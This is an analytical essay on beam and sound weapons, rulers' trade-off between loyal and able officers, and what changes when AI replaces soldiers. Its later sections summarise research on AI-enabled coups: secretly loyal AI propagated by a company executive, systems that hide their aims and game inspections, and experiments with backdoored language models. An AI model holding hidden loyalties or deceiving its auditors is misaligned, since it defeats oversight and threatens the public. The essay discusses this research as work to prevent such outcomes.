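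Leonidas, made by the American company Epirus, is the best-known microwave weapon. The US Army ordered four prototypes for $66 million in 2023 and two improved versions for $43.5 million in 2025. In August 2025 Epirus demonstrated Leonidas to military observers in Indiana and reported that it had stopped all 61 drones, 49 of them with a single pulse. No laser could stop nearly as many drones in the same time, but these figures come from the seller. The demonstration is also a poor guide to how Leonidas would perform against shielded drones or an attack from several directions.

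The Federation of American Scientists' *Army Directed Energy Weapons, and More from CRS* (2018) quotes the Congressional Research Service's warning that secrecy makes outside study of microwave programmes "problematic". UA.News' *Israel reports progress in laser and missile defense* says that Israel's Rafael and Elbit are also working on microwave weapons to disable drone swarms.

Armed forces have also considered microwaves for crowd control. The American Active Denial System uses very short radio waves to heat the outer layer of skin, so that people feel burning pain and move away. The United States sent one to Afghanistan in 2010 and withdrew it without using it.

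### Why sound makes a poor weapon

The decibel scale measures sound in ratios, and every 20 decibels (dB) multiplies the pressure by ten. As sound spreads out from a small source, its pressure halves each time the distance doubles, a loss of 6 dB. The level at a distance of *r* metres is therefore:

level at *r* = level at 1 m − 20 log₁₀(*r*)

A very powerful device that produces 160 dB at 1 m would produce about 140 dB at 10 m, 120 dB at 100 m and 100 dB at 1 km. Air also absorbs sound, particularly at high pitch. For a mild, humid day, the international standard ISO 9613 gives a further loss of about 9 dB per kilometre at 2,000 hertz and 23 dB at 4,000 hertz. The higher note would reach someone a kilometre away at about 77 dB, roughly as loud as a vacuum cleaner.

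Sound of 120 dB can harm people. NIOSH, the American institute for workplace safety, recommends a daily noise limit that a worker would reach in about nine seconds at that level. But good ear protection can reduce the level by 20 or 30 dB. *Acoustic Weapons* (2001), a review by the physicist Jürgen Altmann, found that strong audible sound causes discomfort, pain and hearing loss, but that infrasound, which is too low to hear, doesn't have the drastic effects journalists had described.

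The main acoustic equipment in service is the long-range acoustic device, a loudspeaker that sends speech or a piercing tone in a fairly narrow beam. An American company developed it after suicide bombers in a small boat attacked the destroyer *Cole* in 2000, so that crews could warn approaching boats before firing. Many navies and police forces now own these devices. Their advertised ranges, which can exceed a kilometre, are the distances at which people can hear a message. The sound causes pain only at much shorter distances. Each use costs little more than the electricity.

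Acoustic devices have caused injuries at close range. A woman said she permanently lost some of her hearing after police used one at a 2009 protest in Pittsburgh, and the city paid her $72,000. New York's police agreed in 2021 to stop using the devices' piercing tone.

### Alleged sonic attacks

On 15 March 2025, a huge crowd in Belgrade was standing in silence for people killed when a railway station canopy collapsed. Part of the crowd suddenly scattered in panic. Many of those present described a roar like a vehicle or aircraft rushing towards them, and Serbian rights groups collected thousands of statements. The government acknowledged that its police owned long-range acoustic devices but denied using them. It invited Russia's security service, the FSB, to investigate. The FSB supported the denial, but it was hardly independent, since Russia is friendly with the Serbian government.

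In April 2025 the European Court of Human Rights told Serbia to prevent any use of sonic devices for crowd control, but said it had not decided whether anyone had used one in March. The accounts describe a low roar, which fits a standard acoustic device poorly because such devices produce speech or a high tone. A much smaller cause can also start a panic that spreads through a crowd. Neither the FSB's report nor the court's order established what happened.

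The evidence from Venezuela is thinner. After American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the White House press secretary shared an account attributed to one of Maduro's guards. It described something like an intense wave of sound, after which men bled from the nose and vomited blood. The guard was anonymous, and no medical records accompanied the account. President Trump later spoke of a secret weapon he called the "discombobulator", which he said had stopped the enemy's equipment from working. If that is true, jamming or a cyberattack would explain it better than sound.

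From late 2016, American diplomats in Cuba, and later officials elsewhere, reported the headaches, dizziness and other symptoms now called "Havana syndrome", often after hearing a strange noise. Alexander Stubbs and Fernando Montealegre-Z (2019) found that a recording of the supposed weapon matched the call of a Caribbean cricket. In 2020 a committee of the US National Academies judged pulsed radio waves the most plausible explanation for some cases. But researchers at the National Institutes of Health reported in 2024 that brain scans showed no significant differences between the people affected and a comparison group.

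American intelligence agencies have mostly doubted that a foreign enemy was responsible for Havana syndrome. In January 2025, five of seven still considered it very unlikely. One of the other two saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a new weapon on a small number of people, and the other saw a similar chance that one had developed such a weapon. CNN reported a year later that the Pentagon was testing a device, bought in an undercover operation, that emits pulsed radio waves. If a weapon did cause some of the cases, radio waves are a much more likely cause than sound.

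### How the weapons compare with AI

| | Military AI | Lasers | Microwaves | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Range of tasks** | Analysing images, planning, guiding drones, cyberattacks, office work | Destroying small targets, blinding sensors | Disabling electronics | Hailing, warning and repelling people |
| **Reach** | As far as the network or vehicle that carries it | A few km, perhaps 10, in clear air | About 1 km for Britain's weapon | Painful at up to roughly 100 m, audible much further |
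| **Cost per use** | $50–300 for a drone's guidance module, about $85 for one long cyber test | US Navy: $1.15–9.20; UK government: £10 | UK government: about 10p | Mostly electricity |
| **People replaced** | Some analysts, planners and pilots | Few | Few | Few |
| **Ease of copying** | Often months for software, longer for the skills to use it | Hard, because of the optics, power and cooling | Moderately hard, because of the high-power electronics | Easy |
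| **Countermeasures** | Deception, corrupted data, unfamiliar conditions | Fog, smoke, shielding, large numbers | Shielding, filters, distance | Ear protection, distance |

The costs are not fully comparable because the figures for beam weapons exclude the cost of the weapon itself. These figures are also government estimates, and none comes from an independent audit of a laser or microwave weapon in regular service.

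### Why lasers need AI, and AI drones make lasers useful

Lasers are precise but can hit only one target at a time. Suppose that a group of drones approaches at 50 metres per second and a laser can reach them from 2 km away. The drones cross that zone in 40 seconds. If the laser needs 5 seconds to destroy one and turn to the next, it stops 8:

drones stopped = (range ÷ speed) ÷ time per target = (2,000 ÷ 50) ÷ 5 = 8

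If 20 drones arrive together, 12 get past a single laser. Three lasers could stop all 20 if they never missed and never fired at the same drone. At 650 km/h, the speed of the drones in DragonFire's test, the drones would cross the zone in 11 seconds, and one laser would stop two. An attacker can therefore defeat an excellent laser with more drones or faster ones.

AI can help the defender use those seconds by telling drones from birds, choosing which drone to attack first, and holding the beam on a weak spot. An American test laser, the Layered Laser Defense, used AI to improve its tracking and targeting, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2022 it shot down a drone that stood in for a cruise missile. Software can't do much to shorten the time it takes to melt metal, but if it cut the total time per target from 5 seconds to 4, the laser in the example would stop 10 drones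 instead of 8.

The same arithmetic gives a defender a reason to remove people from the decision. If an officer took 2 seconds to approve each shot, the time per target would rise to 7 seconds, and the laser would stop only 5 drones. An officer could approve the whole group at once, but would then be less likely to notice a friendly aircraft among the drones.

AI also helps the attacker. Drones that guide themselves despite jamming leave the defender fewer ways to stop them, which makes lasers and microwaves more valuable. Software can also time the drones' arrival so that they all enter a laser's range at once. Defenders therefore combine weapons. Greenberg (2026), in *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam, pairing missiles with laser pulses*, reports that Israel has tested the two systems together against large groups of drones or missiles. A microwave weapon could attack a dense group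 at close range, while missiles hit the targets that the beams couldn't reach or couldn't engage in time.

### When a beam is the better purchase

States treat AI differently from these weapons mainly because it is a general-purpose technology. A better laser protects a ship, but better AI could aim that laser and also help the ship's officers translate intercepted messages and order spare parts. A rival's lead in AI would also be more frightening than a lead in lasers, because it could speed up the invention of other weapons. Laser weapons also lack the civilian market that pushes armed forces to adopt AI.

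Spending reflects this difference, though the categories overlap. The Pentagon requested about $790 million for unclassified directed-energy programmes in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, much of it for the drones and boats themselves.

AI also appeals to rulers because it could replace subordinates who might disobey. Heat rays and loudspeakers don't remove that risk, because someone still has to point them at a crowd, and that person may refuse to do it.

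A beam weapon can still be the better purchase for a narrow job. A laser suits a port, refinery or air base with plenty of electricity, mostly clear weather and frequent attacks by small groups of drones. Leaving aside upkeep, a $100 million laser pays for itself after 100 shots if each one replaces a $1 million missile, but it needs 10,000 shots if each replaces a $10,000 interceptor. The Navy estimates that other ship defences cost $70 million to $150 million per system, so a laser is easier to justify if it replaces one of them than if the ship carries both.

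A microwave weapon makes more sense for a base that expects larger groups of drones, if government trials confirm results like those Epirus reported. A town in a foggy region, or one that drones attack only a few times a year, would probably do better with cheap interceptors.

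## Why rulers often prefer loyal officers to able ones

Rulers have often chosen loyal officers over competent ones, and there is good evidence that this has made them lose battles. Their reasons are harder to establish, because rulers seldom explain their appointments honestly.

### The dictator and his vizier

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained the choice with a small model in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). A dictator employs a vizier, or chief minister, to judge how strong a challenger is. The challenger offers the vizier a bribe to betray the dictator. If the vizier accepts, a strong challenger will topple the dictator and pay the bribe, but a weak one will fail and the vizier will get nothing.

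Let *q* be the chance that the challenger is strong, *w* the vizier's wage, and θ his competence, from 0 to 1. A strong challenger always looks strong to the vizier, but a weak one also looks strong with probability 1 − θ. When a challenger looks strong, the chance that he really is strong is therefore:

*q* ÷ (*q* + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*))

The vizier multiplies the bribe by that chance and compares the result with his wage, which he is sure to get if he stays loyal. He stays loyal if the bribe is at most:

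*w* + (1 − θ)((1 − *q*)/*q*)*w*

Suppose the wage is 1 and the challenger is as likely to be strong as weak. A fully ignorant vizier can't tell whether the plot will work, so it takes a bribe of more than 2 to buy his support. A fully competent vizier knows that a strong challenger's plot will work, so anything above 1 is enough. If a strong challenger's funds are equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 4, the ignorant vizier stays loyal 50% of the time and the competent one 25%.

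The difference depends heavily on how often challengers are strong. At a wage of 1, these are the largest bribes that viziers would refuse:

| Chance that the challenger is strong | Ignorant (θ = 0) | Half competent (θ = 0.5) | Fully competent (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1 |

A vizier's ignorance protects a ruler best when most challengers are weak, because the vizier can't pick out the rare strong one. Egorov and Sonin claim that weak and vulnerable dictators are the most inclined to sacrifice competence. The inequality alone doesn't establish that, since the choice also depends on how much the dictator would lose if he fell from power and how much bad advice would harm him.

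A dictator could try to buy loyalty instead. With even odds, a fully competent vizier on a wage of 2 is as hard to bribe as an ignorant one on a wage of 1. But the vizier has to trust the dictator to keep paying once the danger has passed. Threats are also limited, because a fallen dictator can't punish anyone.

*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a Moscow Times column by one of the two economists, calls this a "toy model", like the simplified atom in school physics. The model can show why a sensible ruler might hire someone incompetent, but it is too crude for precise forecasts.

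### Repression raises the stakes

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2023) extends the argument to explain why dictators' judgment so often gets worse. In the extended model, the winner of a power struggle can spare the loser or repress him, in the harshest case by killing him. Repression makes another challenge less likely in the next period, but it also gives the winner a reputation for repression, so a later opponent who defeats him will not dare to let him live. Because he now has more to lose from defeat, he chooses advisers who are less likely to betray him but also less able, and their poor advice makes a serious mistake more likely.

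The vizier example shows how the stakes affect the choice. Suppose that the dictator can pay 1 for a defence that always works, and that losing power would cost him *L*. He defends himself when the vizier reports a strong challenger, and a bribed vizier reports a weak one. With a wage of 1, even odds and the same range of bribes, his average cost is:

*L*(2 + θ)/8 + (2 − θ)²/8

The first part is the cost of betrayal, which rises with the vizier's competence. The second part is the cost of defences, including needless ones against weak challengers, and it falls with competence. The cheapest choice for the dictator changes with the stakes:

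| Cost of losing power (*L*) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | No vizier, and never pay for a defence |
| 1 to 2 | A fully competent vizier |
| 2.2 | A vizier with a competence of 0.9 |
| 2.3 | A vizier with a competence of 0.85 |
| Above about 2.34 | No vizier, and always pay for a defence |

In this example, the dictator chooses a less competent vizier as the stakes rise, but only over a narrow range. Beyond that range, he does better to ignore all advice and assume the worst. Egorov and Sonin limit their analysis to cases where he still wants an adviser.

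In the revised model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a poor adviser can also overlook a real threat, so a ruler can fall even if nobody betrays him. In one possible outcome, every leader expects to die when he loses power, so each has reason to kill his rivals, and the killing continues. In another, which is possible under some conditions, leaders spare one another and can employ abler people. Something like this happened in nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of the 54 leaders held office more than once.

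Vladimir Putin's appointments fit the theory, since he has put as many as seven former bodyguards into high positions. But a leader who rules for 25 years also grows old and gets rid of colleagues who could have stopped him, so repression isn't the only possible reason for his mistakes. In 2023 the economists wrote that the war would very probably be the regime's undoing, but they left that forecast out of the 2026 version. The Spanish dictator Francisco Franco seems to be an exception to the theory, because he appointed able economic reformers in the late 1950s, well into his rule. The economists reply that repression in Spain had already fallen sharply by then.

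### Two viziers, and viziers with better prospects

A ruler can employ able people more safely if a plot needs more than one of them. Suppose two fully competent viziers get separate offers, each between 0 and 4, and the plot fails unless both accept. Each holds out for 2, rather than the 1 that a single vizier would accept, because there is an even chance that the other will stay loyal and leave him with nothing. The chance that both accept is 25%, compared with 75% for a single competent vizier. Egorov and Sonin draw the same conclusion from a more general version, in which a ruler with two lieutenants can choose abler ones.

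This works only if the two can't coordinate, so a ruler who relies on it has a reason to keep his commanders apart and suspicious of one another. That will hurt him if they ever have to fight a war together.

Able subordinates may also be less loyal because they have better prospects under the next ruler. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a subordinate who does a job, such as running the economy, and chooses how loyal to be. A new ruler would want to keep a good economist or general but would have little use for a mediocre one, so the mediocre one has more to lose if the present ruler falls.

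The two explanations call for different precautions. If able officers are dangerous because they know when a plot will succeed, a ruler can keep information from them. If they are dangerous because a successor would employ them, the ruler can make that less likely, for instance by involving them in crimes the successor would punish.

In these models, the subordinate only helps someone else take power. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a model, written with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the deputy may seize power himself. An able deputy is more useful, but the ruler must give him a larger share of the spoils to prevent a coup. Most rulers therefore settle for someone of middling ability. An able ruler can choose a better deputy because he is more likely to win a fight between them. Kemal Atatürk relied on the talented İsmet İnönü for most of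 his fifteen years in power, while Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular deputy and often acted as his own defence minister. Gehlbach uses these cases to illustrate the model, not to test it.

### Why an able army may let a ruler fall

The guardianship dilemma is that an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Scholars have usually concluded that rulers put up with able officers only when they face a strong threat from outside the regime. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev's *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015) offers a different solution in which, as Egorov and Sonin summarise the model, the ruler appoints the most competent general and keeps him in check by underfunding him.

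Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that rulers have reason to fear able officers mainly because they may stay in their barracks while protesters or rebels remove the ruler, rather than because they may stage a coup. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers have little reason to take risks for the old ruler.

Suppose, for illustration, that an officer values his career at 10. He can certainly save the ruler by fighting, but would lose 3 by doing so, leaving him with 7. If he serves in an able army, he may have an 80% chance of keeping his career under the new government, so standing aside is worth 8 and he does not fight. If he serves in a militia made up of the ruler's relatives, his chance may be only 20%, so standing aside is worth 2 and he fights. The able officer would fight too if the rebels meant to destroy the whole officer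 corps and his chance of keeping his career fell to 10%.

Paine concludes that a competent army will be loyal only when the ruler faces a radical movement that threatens everyone at the top. Rulers therefore have less reason to favour competence than earlier theories suggested, even when they face strong opposition at home.

Egypt is a good example of what Paine describes. Its army declined to save President Hosni Mubarak from mass protests in February 2011, and then governed the country itself. Iran's revolution is a weaker example. In February 1979 the Shah's generals declared the army neutral, and within days revolutionary courts began to execute some of them. A radical movement can make officers loyal to a ruler only if they recognise in time the danger it poses to them.

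### What coup-proofing costs in battle

Coup-proofing means making it harder for officers to overthrow a ruler, often in ways that weaken the military's ability to fight. A ruler may set up a rival force, such as a presidential guard, or move commanders around before they form close ties. He may also forbid large exercises, since troops who practise moving on a city could use that training in a coup. Requiring colonels to get permission from the capital for small decisions makes it harder for them to plot, but also slows their response to an attack.

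These measures don't always make a ruler safer. Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that rival forces make coups less likely to succeed, but that creating a new one can provoke officers who fear losing their influence.

Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) has some of the best evidence that protecting a regime against coups makes its army fight worse. She compared North with South Vietnam, and Iraq with Iran during their war in the 1980s, examining how each army handled promotions, training, command and information sharing. South Vietnam had generous American equipment, but many of its units fought worse than the North's. Talmadge also compared units within the same army, and the same army at different times. National wealth and culture can't easily explain why some units of an army fight better than others, or why an army improves within a few years. Her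 comparisons show a good deal about how coup-proofing weakens armies, but four countries are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

Iraq is her most useful case because Saddam Hussein changed how he ran the army during the Iran-Iraq War. At first, he promoted officers for loyalty and kept tight control from Baghdad. After Iran captured the Fao peninsula in February 1986, he gave capable generals more freedom and let the Republican Guard, his elite force, train for large attacks. Iraq retook Fao in under two days in April 1988. The reforms contributed to the victory, as did Iraq's use of chemical weapons and Iran's exhaustion.

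In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars* (2011), Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt looked for the same effect in a larger set of cases, drawn from wars fought between 1967 and 1999. They measured coup-proofing by how far each state had divided its ground forces among rival organisations, and effectiveness by comparing the casualties each side inflicted with those it suffered. States that had coup-proofed more than their opponents tended to do worse.

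That result supports Talmadge's, but a count of rival forces doesn't show whether a ruler promotes officers for loyalty or bans exercises. Cause and effect may also be partly reversed. A ruler whose army is already divided and unreliable has the most reason to set up a second one, and the original army might have lost even without a rival.

Cameron Brown, Christopher Fariss and Blake McMahon argued in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* (2016) that rulers who weaken their armies turn to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to compensate. Machines that needed fewer officers could appeal to these rulers for the same reason.

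### When rulers bring able officers back

A foreign enemy can make incompetence more dangerous than disloyalty. The historian Roger Reese counted about 34,000 officers discharged from the Soviet armed forces between 1937 and 1939, during Stalin's purges. By May 1940 the army had reinstated more than 11,000 of them. The secret police arrested Konstantin Rokossovsky in 1937. He left prison in 1940 and became one of the best Soviet commanders of the war against Germany. In October 1942, with German troops in Stalingrad, Stalin stopped requiring commanders to share authority with political commissars.

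Iran's revolutionary government had jailed many pilots from the Shah's air force as suspected enemies, but it released some of them to fly again soon after Iraq invaded in September 1980. Saddam waited more than five years to trust his generals, and that trust didn't last. After the war he put Maher Abd al-Rashid, one of his most successful commanders, under house arrest.

A ruler facing a foreign threat may still choose loyal commanders over able ones if he fears his own officers more than the enemy. President Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam faced an insurgency backed by the North but kept choosing commanders for their loyalty. He had reason to fear his generals, who overthrew him in November 1963 and had him killed.

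In *How the Party Commands the Gun* (2024), Daniel Mattingly found a similar pattern in thousands of Chinese military appointments. Leaders leaned towards officers with personal ties to them when they faced threats at home, and towards more experienced officers when the threat was foreign. Because Mattingly compared appointments in different periods, his study is better evidence of a trade-off than a few famous purges. But he could measure ability only roughly, using combat experience and similar facts from officers' records.

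### What personnel records leave open

In 1934, 41% of the top officers in the NKVD, Stalin's secret police, had fewer than seven years of schooling. This is weak evidence that Stalin preferred mediocre subordinates, because the figure has no comparison group. Many Soviet adults of that generation had little schooling, and the Communist Party favoured recruits from working-class and peasant families. Schooling is also a poor measure of skill at running informers. A better test would compare the officers Stalin promoted with similar officers he passed over.

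For *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (2020), Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel studied the records of 4,287 officers who served under Argentina's military dictatorship. Officers who had done badly at the military academy were more likely to join the intelligence battalion at the centre of the regime's repression.

Scharpf and Gläßel attribute mediocrity in the secret police to career pressure, without assuming that the ruler fears talent. The army forced out officers who failed to win promotion, but weak performers could save their careers by doing secret police work. Abler officers had less reason to accept it. Something similar may have happened in the NKVD. If so, a ruler can end up with mediocre secret police officers without having chosen them for their mediocrity.

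### The removals in China

The recent purge of China's senior officers raises the same difficulty. In October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the Communist Party had expelled nine of them. They included He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body through which the party commands the armed forces. In January 2026 the ministry said investigators were looking into Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Of the seven people named to the commission in 2022, that left only Xi Jinping, its chairman, and Zhang Shengmin, who had overseen military discipline.

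The removal of Zhang Youxia and Liu looks like a choice of loyalty over ability, though Zhang had seemed to be one of the most loyal officers. Both had fought in China's border conflict with Vietnam, and so had combat experience that few serving Chinese officers have. The army's official newspaper accused them of undermining the system that gives Xi, as chairman, the final say over the armed forces. But Zhang's father had served with Xi's in the civil war, and Xi had kept Zhang on past the usual retirement age.

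The other main explanation is corruption, which the government cited in many of the earlier cases. It is plausible because several of those investigations involved officers who had bought weapons for the military or served in the missile force. If commanders sold promotions or accepted faulty equipment, removing them could make the army more competent. The Wall Street Journal also reported an allegation that Zhang had passed nuclear secrets to the United States, but no public evidence has confirmed it. Even a true accusation of corruption can be a pretext if Xi tolerates the same conduct in officers he trusts.

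The choice of replacements should reveal more about Xi's motives than the charges do. If he passes over officers with strong records for people with personal ties to him, loyalty was probably his main concern. The corruption charges become more believable if he promotes capable officers from outside his circle. Until he fills the posts, he has fewer experienced commanders to tell him whether a plan to invade Taiwan would work.

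## What changes when a machine replaces the officer

Xi has to fill his empty posts with people, and a general skilled enough to take Taiwan might also seem a threat to him. A machine that fought well and always obeyed would spare a ruler the choice between ability and loyalty. Whether such a machine is possible depends on why officers obey or betray their rulers, and on who controls the machine.

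### Bribes, ambition, fear, conscience and knowledge

A drone has no use for money, so the dictator in Egorov and Sonin's model would not have to worry about a challenger bribing it, as one might bribe an officer. But a challenger could still bribe the engineers who can change the drone's software. If one engineer can alter a thousand drones, it could make sense to offer that engineer far more than any single officer.

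Ambition also matters less for a simple machine such as targeting software, which has no career to advance, whereas an able general can expect a good job under the next ruler. The exception would be a much more advanced system that developed its own aims during training and hid them, which some AI researchers worry about. A ruler couldn't satisfy such a system with a promotion, as they might an ambitious officer.

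Fear of punishment keeps many officers in line. A ruler can delete or retrain a machine, but threatening to do so won't deter it. SuperSummary's study guide to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's book *Nexus* gives this immunity to fear as one reason regimes struggle to control AI. Yet the same immunity could help a ruler in a crisis. Paine's able officers stand aside during a revolt because they hope to keep their careers under the new government. A machine has no career to protect, so it wouldn't have this reason to stand aside.

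A ruler can only guess which orders an officer's conscience will lead him to refuse. A machine has no conscience, but its makers can train it to refuse certain orders. If the ruler controls that training, he can remove the refusals before he needs the machine.

Finally, an able vizier is dangerous because he can tell when a plot will succeed. Machines bring back more of an officer's dangers as they take over more of his job. A drone that recognises tanks holds no information about the palace, but an AI system that sorts the ruler's intelligence reports and plans his budget may hold more than any vizier did. Even if the system doesn't seek power, a conspirator with access could use it to find out which guard units are short of men.

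### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of how machines could end the trade-off between loyalty and competence, an outcome the researchers want to prevent. They start from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who each hold a little power because they can stop cooperating. If machines did their jobs, that power would pass to whoever commanded the machines.

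The most direct route is singular loyalty, where an AI system is built to obey one person or small group above law and institution. People could build such a system without planning a coup. In one of the report's invented scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. A head of state also has a respectable reason to ask for obedience, since he is often the formal commander of the armed forces.

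A leader might also trick such a system, since it would probably know less than a soldier about recent events. If its makers had trained it to follow the letter of the law, it might act on a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

A coup plotter wouldn't need enough machines to replace the whole army. Davidson and colleagues cite coups that succeeded with 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and with ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. But such small groups succeed because the rest of the army doesn't intervene, so a plotter with a few hundred robots would still need thousands of human soldiers to hold back.

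Secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve someone other than its apparent master. A ruler should fear it as he would a general in an enemy's pay. An ordinary backdoor makes software misbehave when it receives a particular signal, whereas a secretly loyal system would work for its real master even in situations nobody had foreseen.

Davidson and colleagues think the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company. He would first make the company's internal AI systems loyal to him. Those systems would do most of the research for the next generation and build the same loyalty into it, and each generation would do the same until one reached the army. Inspecting that system at the time of purchase may be too late, because it could put great effort into passing the inspection.

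Experiments have produced crude versions of a machine with a hidden loyalty. Lamerton describes small language models trained to urge users, in certain narrow circumstances, to take extreme actions in favour of a particular politician. Auditors who could only question the models had trouble detecting the loyalty, but monitoring the training data revealed it. A ruler who buys a finished system may never be shown that data.

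Exclusive access means that a few people control AI far better than anyone else's. It could help them to plan a coup, hack other people's weapons or build their own in secret, even if the army had never fielded any AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest AI company could have chips capable of about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run this many human-equivalent workers:

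- 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million at the low end
- 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion at the high end

Even the low figure would give one person a formidable staff. But the calculation assumes that the hardest part, building AI that can match human experts, has already been done.

Each of the three routes needs something different:

| | What the AI must be able to do | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| **Singular loyalty** | Replace soldiers and officials, including their physical work | The state deploys it widely, and one person's orders outrank the law |
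| **Secret loyalty** | Pursue a hidden aim flexibly and pass tests | Few people oversee its development, and the state then deploys it |
| **Exclusive access** | Outdo top human experts at weapons design, strategy or hacking | One group has a large lead and keeps others out |

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that all three need AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote in April 2025. AI has since improved quickly at hacking, as the AI Security Institute's tests show, but robots that could search a building and arrest the people inside still look much further off.

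The lead needed for exclusive access may also be hard to keep. In the institute's cyber tests, open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. Davidson and colleagues reply that a few months could matter far more once AI does AI research. They cite Davidson's own estimate of a 40% chance that the first four months after that point would bring three years' worth of progress, but that is one researcher's forecast of something that has never happened. Most dictators don't have a leading AI company in their country anyway, so they would be customers of whoever did have exclusive access.

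### What reluctant officers did in Seoul

Soldiers who hesitate are a problem for a ruler, but they can protect everyone else. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which could vote to end it. He ordered the troops to break down the door and pull out the people inside, according to the judgment in Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*.

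Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, describes what several officers did next. Won, a law professor at Seoul National University, admires them, and some of the evidence that has come out since is less flattering. The main events, from Won's account, later testimony and prosecutors' findings, were:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law |
| 22:46 | Colonel Kim Moon-sang refuses to let military helicopters into Seoul's airspace, the first of three refusals |
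| 23:40 | The helicopters reach the Assembly |
| 00:50–01:00 | The special forces commander reportedly passes on the order to drag lawmakers out |
| 01:02 | The Assembly votes to end martial law |
| 01:04 | Colonel Cho Sung-hyun reportedly tells a unit on its way to the Assembly that it must bring everyone out |
| About 01:24 | Cho tells the unit to wait |

Kim's refusals are the clearest case. He turned the helicopters away because their crews would not explain clearly why they were coming. Won estimates that this delayed them by 40 minutes. Without the delay, they would have landed at about 11 p.m., two hours before the vote, when fewer lawmakers had reached the building.

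Military lawyers also objected. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young advised the Army's 1st Corps that its orders were illegal, and it sent no troops, though other corps did. At the counterintelligence command, the legal director and all six of her colleagues opposed a plan to seize the election commission's servers. Their opposition didn't fully stop the operation, and soldiers still entered the commission's building, took phones from the staff on duty and photographed the computer system.

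Two of the best-known refusals are in dispute. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, told parliament that Yoon had ordered him to drag out the lawmakers and that he had not done so, Michigan Public (2024) reported. But one of his brigade commanders testified that Kwak passed the order on to him by secure phone, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*.

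Colonel Cho became famous for telling his troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly. The defence ministry gave him a medal for it in 2025. The following August, a special prosecutor charged him with taking part in the insurrection, reversing an earlier prosecutor's decision. Investigators believe he changed his orders only after the lawmakers had voted, according to the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. His lawyers reply that he thought he was in an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and that he held his troops back on purpose, according to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. No court had ruled on the charge when that article was published.

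The Constitutional Court credited citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties by military and police forces" for the Assembly's quick vote. Lawmakers who climbed fences to get past the police also deserve some credit. Most of the soldiers and police who helped did so by acting slowly, and few openly refused. Business Standard's *Ex-South Korean President Yoon appeals life sentence for martial law decree* reports that the trial court found Yoon meant to hold unchecked power for a "considerable time". He denies wrongdoing, and a ruling on his appeal is due in January, according to Reuters' *South Korea's Supreme Court orders retrial for ex-PM Han*.

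Machines that obeyed only the president would have removed the delays caused by officers who asked for a reason, consulted a lawyer or moved slowly in the hope that the vote would come first. But today's machines couldn't have done the whole job. Drones can't carry people out of a building, so a president with only drones would have had to kill the lawmakers or let them vote.

Engineers might instead be able to build refusal into a machine, which in some respects might do better than the officers in Seoul. Its refusals would be the same in every unit, whereas one Korean corps stayed in barracks while others marched. Kim's rule that nobody enters the airspace without stating a purpose is also easy to write as software. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to refuse some orders even when a leader insists that they are legal.

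But someone would have to decide in advance what counts as illegal, and the president might be able to change the rules. A machine would also have had to judge within minutes, from what its commanders told it, whether martial law was valid. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule, after hearing lawyers for both sides.

Rulers can also benefit when officers refuse orders. In August 1991, hardliners detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and planned to storm the Russian parliament, where his rival Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within days. If the hardliners had commanded machines that obeyed whoever gave orders in Moscow, Gorbachev might have lost power for good that August instead of in December.

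### Loyalty moves to engineers and suppliers

A ruler who replaces officers with machines still needs people to build, update, supply and repair them, and some of those people may work for a foreign company. In September 2022, Ukraine asked SpaceX to switch on its Starlink satellite internet around Crimea so that naval drones could attack Russian ships. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused. Although Ukrainians owned and steered the drones, a businessman in another country decided whether the attack could go ahead. An AI supplier could be in a similar position, and it may also write limits on use into its contract.

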